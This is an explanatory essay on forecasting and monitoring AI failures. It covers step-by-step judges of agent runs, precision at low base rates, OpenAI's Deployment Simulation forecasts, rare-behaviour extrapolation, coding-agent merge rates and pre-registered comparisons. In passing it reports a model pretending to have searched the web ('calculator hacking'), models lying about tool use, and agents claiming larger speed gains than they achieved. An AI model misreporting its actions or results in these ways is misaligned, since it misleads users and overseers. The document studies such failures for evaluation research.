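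Mohammadi compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from, because a judge that flags 60% of the faulty runs and 60% of their clean versions has not distinguished between them. A larger model that was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply caught 61% of the faults, but it flagged faulty runs only 16 percentage points more often than their clean versions. When the same model checked every step, the difference was 83 points.

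However, these were injected faults. When a language model ran the support desk itself, a rule-based checker found failures in 13 of 60 runs. The step-by-step judge flagged only six of those 13, and it also flagged four of the other 47.

Flagging everything is also a useful baseline for other kinds of audit. Zhao and colleagues used an agent's configuration, before any run, to identify permissions it doesn't need. Flagging every permission had an F1 of 0.601, which is most of the 0.654 achieved by a set of five simple rules and the 0.695 achieved by a language model. On the configurations that both the rules and the model judged, the model led by 0.048, with an interval from 0.021 to 0.074.

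The same problem arises in identifying which agents are responsible for a team's failure. On one benchmark, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent gave an F1 of 49.2%, almost equal to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

### Ranking runs when failures are rare

Most of these tests contain far more failures than a well-run deployment would. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on this:

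precision = (share failing × share of failures caught) ÷ (share failing × share of failures caught + share succeeding × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs fail, and a monitor catches 80% of failures but also flags 10% of successful runs. It flags 80 of the 100 failures and 990 of the 9,900 successes, so only 7.5% of its 1,070 flags are correct. Overall, it classifies 90% of runs correctly, while always predicting success would classify 99% correctly.

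The monitor is still useful, because a flagged run is 7.5 times as likely to have failed as an average one. Finding each failure takes about 13 checks, so reviewing all 1,070 flags is worthwhile only if an uncaught failure costs more than about 13 times as much as a check. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8% for half the flags to be right.

The precision of published monitors also depends on how often runs fail. A version of Naagarajan and Streif's detector that combined activations, wording and tool errors caught 63% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 10% of successful ones. In their test, 87% of runs had failed, and 98% of the runs it flagged were failures. With the same error rates, that share would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% failed. They conclude that the monitor should rank runs for people to review instead of replacing that review.

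Small tests can't show that false alarms are rare enough. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised none on 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of its flags could be right. If 1% were faulty, it would take about 425 clean runs without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that at least half of its flags would be right.

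Reviewers with limited time find more failures by checking the highest-scoring runs first than by picking flags at random. Suppose they can check 100 of the 10,000 runs. A random 100 of the monitor's 1,070 flags would contain seven or eight failures. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, this monitor has an AUROC of about 0.93, and its 100 highest-scoring runs would contain about 36 failures. Under the same assumption, the top 100 from a monitor with an AUROC of 0.787 would contain about 11.

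Base rates can improve the ranking further. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 runs are database migrations, which fail 5% of the time, and the other 9,000 runs contain the remaining 50 failures. If the monitor catches 80% of failures and flags 10% of successes in both groups, it flags 135 migrations, and 40 of those flags are right. Reviewers who can check 135 runs would expect these results:

| How they choose 135 runs | Failures found |
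|---|---|
| At random | 1 |
| Random migrations | 7 |
| Random flagged runs | 10 |
| Flagged migrations | 40 |

The combination works this well only if the monitor detects something about the run itself, and not just that migrations often fail.

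## Forecasting failure rates for a whole deployment

Ranking runs helps a team decide which ones to check, but before releasing a new model, a developer also needs to know how many failures to expect in total. The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did, and a more elaborate method has to beat that forecast.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

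In June 2026, OpenAI published one such method, Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). The method takes ChatGPT conversations from an earlier release, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hate speech, invented facts and lies about using a tool. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that show it. After the release, the same model grades real conversations to check the forecasts.

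The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so its results may not hold for those.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues express forecast errors as factors. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by a factor of 1.5. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

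The simulation also correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%) among types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from 64% to nearly 100%. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven of the 13. Three of its six misses were for extremist content, where it found no violations by any model and so predicted no change. The simulation's accuracy was 84% across all tracked categories, including misaligned behaviour such as lying about tools. For forbidden content alone, including rates that barely moved, it was right in 20 of 27 cases.

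### The last release as a forecast

The last release's rate always predicts no change, so it can't predict a direction. It was much more competitive at forecasting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report:

| Change in the real rate | Categories | Simulation closer | Last release closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 9 | 3 | 6 |
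| All | 20 | 11 | 9 |

The first row favours the simulation by construction. If a rate changed by a factor of 1.5, the last-release forecast was wrong by that factor, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change. Over all 20 categories, the published rates give a median error factor of 1.47 for the simulation and 1.53 for the last release. OpenAI could therefore have achieved a median error factor of about 1.5 for GPT-5.4 by copying the old rates.

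The winner also varied between releases. For the nine types of forbidden content with published figures for every release, the median error factors were:

| Release | Simulation | Last release's rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

For their main test on GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used a logarithmic score:

score = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

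Here p is the forecast rate, q is the observed rate, and a lower score is better. Averaged over the 20 categories, the simulation scored slightly worse than the last release, so the test did not support the hypothesis that the simulation forecasts better.

Errors on common behaviours dominate this score. GPT-5.4 invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies, while the simulation forecast 127 and the previous release's rate was 268. Without this category, the simulation would have had the better average. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in 207 of every 100,000 replies, while the simulation forecast 198 and the previous release's rate was 65. Without that category, the previous release's lead would have been about 2.5 times as large. Because removing one category can reverse the result, 20 categories from one release are too few to show which method is better overall.

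Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. They therefore made both sets without knowing the outcomes, but only the March set could have informed the decision to release.

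After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected errors in both baselines. One correction raised the last release's rate of invented facts from 74 to 268 per 100,000, which made that baseline much stronger. The simulation beat the last-release baseline in 11 of 20 categories with the March forecasts, 12 with the April forecasts and 11 after the corrections, but its average score was never significantly better. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

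### A behaviour with no past rate

GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Failure rates from earlier models could not have predicted this. If 200,000 replies by GPT-5 contained no example, GPT-5's rate was probably below 1.5 per 100,000. But that sets no limit on the rate for GPT-5.1, because none of those replies came from it.

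A replay can reveal a new behaviour because the new model writes the replies. Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking by running an automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. They ran the audit after the release, and finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that it would catch others. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a similar result with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Replaying these chats with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use.

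Once an earlier release had a measured rate of calculator hacking, that rate was a better forecast than the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the previous release's rate was 11, while the real rate was 35. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, so any remaining gap from the real rate had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

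Failure rates also changed while a model was in use. The typical variation within one release was larger than the typical change between releases, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation within a release. A developer who forecasts from past rates may do better using the rate from the most recent weeks than the average for the whole previous release.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

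OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A base rate has the same limitation, since a developer who sees no failures in 1,000 tests has little idea how many to expect in a billion queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test. A prompt that fails to produce a harmful answer once may succeed if someone tries it often enough, so they estimate the probability p that each prompt produces one. The chance of at least one harmful answer to n prompts is then

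1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Even if each of 10,000 prompts has only a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

The most dangerous prompts often account for much of the risk. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

Taking logarithms again gives a straight line:

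ln(−ln Q(n)) = ln c − k × ln n

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose the line gives the worst prompt in 100 a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 a 0.1% chance. Then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a 0.6% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 100,000 has a 2% chance.

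Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* tests its forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was still a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by far more.

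The comparison method fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 250 on average, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Both methods estimate only two numbers, so the new method did better because it focused on the most dangerous prompts, not because it was more complex.

The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the most dangerous in the test. They also rely on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the testers, so they can't account for a new method of attack. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. This is easier to calculate than the chance that the model gives any useful instructions, but it is less directly related to the real risk.

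### A table for coding agents

Outsiders rarely have access to a company's conversation logs, but they can see what coding agents do in public software projects. An agent submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, and the project either merges it or doesn't. The AIDev dataset includes 33,596 pull requests by five agents in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of them.

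Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, break down the merge rates by agent and type of task:

| Agent | Pull requests | All tasks | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 92% | 81% | 82% | 68% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 74% | 60% | 68% | 46% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 75% | 57% | 57% | 67% |
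| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 71% | 54% | 43% | 35% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 61% | 38% | 42% | 27% |

Claude Code's 67% for performance comes from only three pull requests, so a forecaster should shrink it towards a broader rate.

Forecasting 71.5% for every pull request gives a Brier score of 0.204. Forecasting each agent's own rate lowers the score to 0.179, and also using all ten common task types lowers it to 0.175. The skill scores relative to the constant forecast are 0.12 and 0.14, so most of the improvement comes from knowing the agent. These scores use the same pull requests that supplied the rates, but there are so many that this makes little difference.

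People use the agents differently, so the merge rates don't show which agent writes the best code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that Codex opens pull requests through the account of the developer who launched it, while Copilot and Devin use separate bot accounts. In AIDev, 58% of the merged pull requests were merged within six minutes. Some merge rates may therefore mainly reflect how often developers accept work they requested themselves.

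### Learned predictors of merging

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, trained boosted trees on a newer version of AIDev with six agents and 71,677 pull requests, of which projects had merged 67.6%. They did not compare the model with a base-rate table, but their published counts are enough to score one:

| Forecast | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
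| Overall merge rate | 0.50 | 0.219 |
| Table of six agents | 0.68 | 0.195 |
| Boosted trees using agent, task type and number of earlier pull requests in the project | 0.74 | 0.185 |
| Boosted trees that also use information from the whole life of the pull request | 0.83 | 0.146 |

The model in the third row uses only what a team would know when the agent opens the pull request. It beats the six-cell table, with a skill of about 0.05 relative to it, but it has two more inputs. A larger table with the same three inputs might do nearly as well. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on older pull requests and tested it on newer ones, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The published counts don't show how the table would have done on the newer pull requests.

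Other reported successes look less impressive when compared with a base rate. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a random forest predicted whether pull requests would be merged with an F1 score of 0.958 and an accuracy of 92.0%. Always predicting a merge gave an F1 of 0.957 and an accuracy of 91.8%, because most pull requests in the data were merged. The forest did rank pull requests somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.68.

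*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.960 for agents' pull requests. One of the most informative of its 64 features is whether the submitter also merged the pull request. This is leakage, because nobody can know the value of that feature until someone has decided what to do with the pull request.

Learned predictors have better evidence behind them in forecasting how much work a pull request will take to review. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), the size of the change alone had an AUROC of 0.93, close to the learned model's 0.96. On projects absent from the training data, size alone fell to 0.65, while the model reached 0.83.

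### The project as a reference class

Using each project's own history could also improve a base-rate table. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make software run faster. Projects that had merged few of their other agent pull requests accepted 33% of these attempts, compared with 84% for projects that had merged many. Russo found that differences between projects accounted for about 39% of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve, even after adjusting for the agent, the change and the project's visible features.

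Rates from one collection may not apply to another. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects merged 475 of 567 pull requests (84%) by Claude Code, compared with 59% in AIDev. The agent has the same name in both samples, but the developers and projects differ.

### Rejected work and failed work

Projects also reject pull requests for reasons other than agent error, so merge rates don't directly measure failure. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests and found clear agent errors in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% had other causes, such as duplicated work or inactivity, and the rest gave no visible reason. The sample came from 9,799 human-reviewed pull requests, 37% of which were rejected. If it is representative, agent errors led to the rejection of 13% to 25% of all 9,799, depending on how many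 of the unexplained rejections were due to errors.

Ehsani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after sorting 600 rejected pull requests. Projects closed 38% without meaningful human review, 23% were duplicates, and only 22% had faults in the code.

Merged code can still be bad. Qi and colleagues reran 30 of the merged performance fixes. Only 18 met the researchers' requirements, while three improved speed by less than the agent had claimed and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found in *Who Finishes the Job?* that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. In the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's.

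Some of these label errors raise the measured failure rate and others lower it, so subtracting the harmless rejections doesn't give the true rate. The errors also affect learned predictors. A model trained on merge decisions may learn which projects ignore agents, much as a model trained on arrests may learn where police patrol.

### Failure rates for company AI projects

News reports and consultants sometimes quote a single failure rate for company AI projects. That rate depends on what counts as a project and what counts as a failure. Suppose 600 companies consider an AI product, 200 try it, 120 adopt it for regular work and 50 report higher profits. The failure rate is 40% if it means trials that did not lead to adoption, and 75% if it means trials that did not lead to higher reported profits. It rises to 92% if it means all companies that considered the product but did not report higher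 profits.

The reported failure rate also depends on who does the counting. A manager who approved a project may call it a success even after the staff have stopped using it, and a consultant who sells help with failing projects benefits from reporting a high rate. Companies that answer a survey may have different failure rates from those that don't. Even an accurate count may be out of date if it covers projects that used much weaker models than current ones.

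A failure rate that mixes customer-service chatbots, fraud detection and coding agents is a poor forecast for any one of them. A company planning a coding agent would learn more by defining failure first and then looking at the results of a few dozen of its own past tasks.

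## Pre-registering the comparison

A team that compares a base-rate table with a learned predictor has to decide what counts as failure, which runs to include, how to measure accuracy and how much work to put into each method. If it makes these choices after seeing some of the results, it can pick the wrong winner even if nobody means to cheat. Pre-registration means recording the choices and the criterion for success in a time-stamped document before anyone sees the outcomes.

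### How honest comparisons go wrong

The choice of measure can make a weak result look strong. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of how often people repost messages on social media. With the same data and model, predictions of whether a post would get at least 10 reposts were close to 100% accurate, while predictions of the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation. Few posts reach 10 reposts, so always predicting "fewer than 10" would also have been right nearly every time. A researcher who tried both could sincerely decide that the yes-or-no question was better and report only that result.

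As in the lending studies, researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Someone who has spent a month on a learned predictor may spend only an afternoon on the base-rate table, and leave in noisy estimates from cells of three runs each that shrinkage would have fixed.

Other mistakes favour the table. Suppose an analyst tries 20 ways of grouping tasks and scores each resulting table against the learned predictor on the same 1,000 test runs. Suppose also that all 20 tables are equally good, and that the gap in squared error between each table and the predictor varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.10 from run to run. The table with the best score will then look about 0.006 better than it is.

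Calculating the table's rates from the test runs distorts the comparison more. If 30% of runs fail overall and the table sorts them into 100 cells of ten runs each, in a way unrelated to failure, it would appear to lower the Brier score from the constant forecast's 0.21 to 0.189. On new runs, the same table would raise the score to 0.231.

### Leakage in civil war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They then examined civil war prediction in detail, because several papers in that area had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression. They found 12 papers that tested predictions on held-out data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and those were the only four that reported that complex models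 did better.

In three of the four papers, the leak came from replacing missing values with estimates based on the available data. Muchlinski and colleagues, who published the earliest of these papers in 2016, filled the gaps in the training and test data together, using a program that also took into account whether a war had started. More than 95% of the values in their test data were missing, so nearly everything their model used to predict war was an estimate based partly on whether one had started. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) then reused the filled-in training data. Wang had written one of two published critiques of the 2016 paper, neither of which identified this error.

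*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, gives the AUROCs before and after correction. The table shows the best complex model in each paper and the logistic regression that did best after correction.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Regression, reported | Regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
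| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The leak helped complex models more because of the pattern it left. For example, the estimates of how much a country's economy depended on farm exports fell within a narrow range during peace. A random forest can learn that values inside a range mean peace, whereas a plain logistic regression can only raise or lower the risk steadily as the value increases. Regressions could still benefit from the leak, and the score of one in the 2016 paper fell from 0.90 to 0.57 after correction. The fourth paper, which isn't in the table, had used proxies for the outcome as features.

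The corrected figures remove the evidence that complex models were better, but they don't prove that simple models were equally good. A test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor test of any method, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Nine of the 12 papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, and its AUROC of 0.85 had an interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

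A team could make the same mistake by filling gaps in its logs of agent runs with a program that uses the record of which runs failed. If the team wants to know how well a predictor works on new tasks, it could also leak information by putting attempts at the same task in both the training and test data. Kapoor and Narayanan found that nobody could have caught the civil war errors by reading the papers. They propose that researchers answer 21 questions, including why each feature would be legitimately available and why the test data could not have influenced training.

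### Registering in two phases

Researchers can't describe a finished model before they have built it, so Hofman and colleagues divide registration into two forms. Researchers complete form A before training any model, and in it they record the research question, the outcome, the features, how they will construct the training and test data, any filtering, the measure of success and the baselines. They may already have looked for missing values and checked the range of each feature, but not examined how the features relate to the outcome.

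They can then train and adjust models freely, as long as they leave the test data alone. When the model is final, they complete form B before testing the model. On the form, they record the method, its settings and random seeds, any earlier access to the test data, and planned secondary analyses. They may change the plans they recorded on form A, but they list every change on form B so that readers can see it.

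Hofman and colleagues tried the forms on six doctoral students who worked on machine learning. Each had a 90-minute session to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers, with 12 measures of the outcome and 24 predictors to choose from. To stop them from hunting for correlations beforehand, the researchers had given them training data with the outcomes shuffled. Several students needed reminders to commit to a plan before training. Hofman and colleagues think that without the forms, some would have tried both predicting categories and predicting a number, then kept whichever did better in training.

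In interviews afterwards, five of the six students saw benefits in the protocol. But when asked what they would do if accuracy on the test data was disappointing, three described changing the model and using the same test data again. They had just completed a form meant to prevent this, so people who use such forms probably need some training too.

The trial had six students and no comparison group, so it can't show whether registration makes accuracy estimates more reliable. Hofman and colleagues also left out the question about baselines because the students might not have known earlier work on the problem. The trial therefore gives no evidence on whether the forms lead researchers to choose better baselines.

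Two checklists help with writing up a study. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) has 32 items for research that bases scientific claims on machine learning, including the reasons for choosing the baselines, details of tuning and measures of uncertainty. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 items for medical prediction models, including a justification of the sample size and details of any registration. Kapoor and colleagues say their checklist doesn't replace pre-registration, and Collins and colleagues say theirs doesn't measure a study's quality.

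### A registered test with 33 runs

Yigit Utku Bulut's *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (September 2026) contains a registered comparison between a simple and a more complex predictor of AI failure. The comparison tested whether signals from the first 512 tokens of a language model's reasoning help predict whether the model will solve a maths problem. The simple predictor was a logistic regression on information available in advance: the problem's difficulty level, its topic, five counts from its text and which of two small models was answering. The more complex predictor added 15 summaries of the model's internal signals, such as its uncertainty about each next token.

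Before seeing any outcomes, Bulut assigned 54 problems to training, 18 to validation and 17 to testing, and fixed the features, the model type and the criterion for success. The criterion was that the 95% interval for the gain in AUROC had to exclude zero. He then used the test problems once, which gave 33 runs. The baseline's AUROC was 0.83 and the rival's was 0.85. The interval for the gain of 0.026 ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the rival failed the criterion. The second registered outcome was whether the model could usually solve the problem in fresh attempts of up to 4,096 tokens. For this outcome, adding the signals lowered the AUROC by 0.090 (interval −0.213 to 0.033).

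Bulut also tried reading the first 128, 256, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and labelled these tests as unregistered. With 256 tokens, the gain on the main outcome was 0.092, more than three times the registered gain, although its interval also included zero. Someone free to choose the number of tokens after seeing the results could have reported this larger gain.

The registered result doesn't show that the baseline and the rival tie, because Bulut registered no margin for a tie. With a margin of 0.02, as in Shi and Assunção's test of monitors, the interval would still be too wide to show one. It allows the signals to raise AUROC by eight times that margin or lower it by more than twice that margin. Narrowing the interval to 0.02 on either side of the estimate would take roughly 30 times as many runs, or about 1,000. Setting a margin afterwards wouldn't help, since anyone could choose one wide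 enough to contain the interval.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a separate re-analysis, supports a firmer conclusion. Bulut used public data with 256 answers to each of 128 maths problems to reconstruct a published probe. The probe predicts whether a model's answer will be correct from its hidden state after four tokens. Over all the problems, its AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. When Bulut compared only answers to the same problem, on 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers, the AUROC was 0.496. As in the agent replays, the pooled figure mostly reflected which problems were hard.

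The interval for the within-problem figure ran from 0.466 to 0.527. This analysis had no registered margin either, but the interval is narrow enough to rule out a large average effect. The upper limit depends on how much weight each problem gets. Bulut had registered weights based on the number of wrong answers. Weighting by the number of right-wrong pairs instead gives an AUROC of 0.515, with an upper limit of 0.562. An unregistered follow-up found three exceptions to the average, problems where wrong answers were fairly easy to detect after four tokens.

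### A registration for agent runs

Suppose a team wants to predict which of its next agent runs its reviewers will flag as bad. It already has a base-rate table and wants to know whether a learned predictor is worth maintaining. On 31 January 2027, it registers this plan:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A reviewer flags the run within seven days of its end. Reviewers check every run and see neither forecast. |
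| Test runs | The first run on each new task from 1 February 2027, excluding only runs that someone cancels before the first step |
| Table | Past flag rates for six task types and two AI models, shrunk towards the overall rate. A new AI model gets the rate for the task type. |
| Rival | Boosted trees using 40 listed features, all available before the run starts |
| Past data | The team fits both methods on runs from July to December 2026 and tunes them on runs from the first three weeks of January, with 50 settings for each. It then freezes both. |
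| Metric | The rival's lead, which is the table's Brier score minus the rival's on the same runs |
| Margin | 0.005 |
| Verdict | A tie if the whole 95% interval for the lead is between −0.005 and 0.005. Otherwise, the rival wins if the whole interval is above zero, and the table wins if it is all below zero. Any other result is inconclusive. |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, after 4,200 runs or on 30 June 2027, whichever comes first. Nobody calculates either score before then. |

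Splitting the data by date makes both methods predict runs that happen after their training data end, as they would when the team uses the forecasts. Nobody should act on the forecasts during the test, because stopping a run early hides whether it would have failed. The flags record what reviewers notice, which may differ from actual failure, just as arrests differ from crimes.

This plan covers forecasts made before a run starts. To test a monitor that reads the run, the team would need several attempts at each task and would have to register within-task AUROC as a measure.

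The margin should depend on what the team would do with better forecasts. A rival that correctly moves the table's forecast by seven percentage points on every run gains about 0.005, because 0.07² is 0.0049. If corrections of that size would hardly change which runs the team checks, the team should choose a larger margin.

To work out how many runs it needs, the team needs to know how much the difference in squared error varies from run to run. Suppose the table forecasts a 30% chance of a flag and the rival forecasts 40%. If a reviewer flags the run, the squared errors are 0.49 and 0.36, a difference of 0.13 in the rival's favour. If nobody flags it, they are 0.09 and 0.16, a difference of 0.07 in the table's favour. If the true chance is 40%, these differences have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The team can estimate the standard deviation for its own forecasts from the January runs.

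With a standard deviation of 0.10, the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.005 is

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.10 ÷ 0.005)² = 56² ≈ 3,100

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a lead half as large would take four times as many runs.

Confirming a tie takes more runs than detecting a lead of 0.005. If the two methods are equally accurate, the team needs about 4,200 runs for an 80% chance that the whole interval falls within the margin, so the plan stops at 4,200. At 50 new tasks a day, the test would take 12 weeks.

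These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which is why the plan uses only one run per task. Runs of the same task tend to turn out alike, so each extra one adds less information. If the team used five runs per task and the differences within a task had a correlation of 0.3, it would need 2.2 times as many runs (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 6,900 instead of 3,100. It would also have to calculate the interval by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs.

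The stopping rule matters because scores fluctuate. Suppose the two methods are equally accurate, but the team checks the interval ten times at equal steps and stops as soon as it excludes zero. The chance of wrongly declaring one method more accurate then rises from 5% to about 19%.

### Does registration slow research down?

Two of the six students in the trial worried about the time and effort registration would take, and one thought it would limit creativity. The protocol leaves researchers free to explore while they build a model, so the restrictions mainly affect the final test. But people may treat a plan as more binding than it is. One student came to prefer a different way of filling gaps in the data but kept to the registered one, even though form B had a place to report such changes.

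Hofman and colleagues expect registration to help most when new data are hard to get. A team that gets new agent runs every day will eventually notice if a predictor has overfitted the old ones. Instead of registering, that team can, with little effort, save both forecasts with a time stamp before each run starts and score them later. It should still fix the measure and the stopping date in advance, or it could pick whichever score or week suits it.

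### Can researchers game it?

A researcher could register a plan and then depart from it without anyone noticing, run the analysis before registering the plan, or register several plans and publish only the one that worked. Public registries such as the Open Science Framework let researchers keep a plan private until they publish. The registry time-stamps the plan itself, which makes backdating harder but can't stop someone from running the analysis first.

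Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead save the forms in a code repository, which records a time for each saved version. Several AI papers from 2026 use such records, but some are hard for outsiders to check. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), "pre-registered" refers to local files without a third-party time stamp. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives a hash of its plan, which is a code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy matches the frozen plan, but only a private repository records when the researchers froze it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which also relies on a private repository, reports that 83 of 88 registered predictions came before their results,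 two did not, and three had no recorded time to compare.

Other researchers made their records easier to check or made it harder to see outcomes early. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) comes with its registration document, version-control tag and analysis code. For *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), the researchers protected the test data with a lock that checked the hash of the plan and code before opening. They also logged every read of the data and kept a dated list of changes to the plan.

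A complete list of registered predictions also shows readers what failed. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that of 14 frozen predictions, seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. OpenAI published its registered test of GPT-5.4 forecasts even though the results did not favour the new method. But *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI journals and conferences don't require registration, so researchers can usually leave a disappointing test unpublished.

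### Registering a bad baseline

Registering a comparison doesn't improve a weak baseline. Entrants in the Georgia parole contest couldn't see the outcomes, but its demographic tables still left out criminal history. Registration also wouldn't have fixed the civil war data if the registered plan had been to fill in missing values in the training and test sets together.

Registering the plan lets other people object before the results exist. The team could show the plan to a colleague who expects the base-rate table to win, and let that colleague choose the table's columns using only past runs. If the learned predictor then wins, the result is harder to blame on a carelessly built table.
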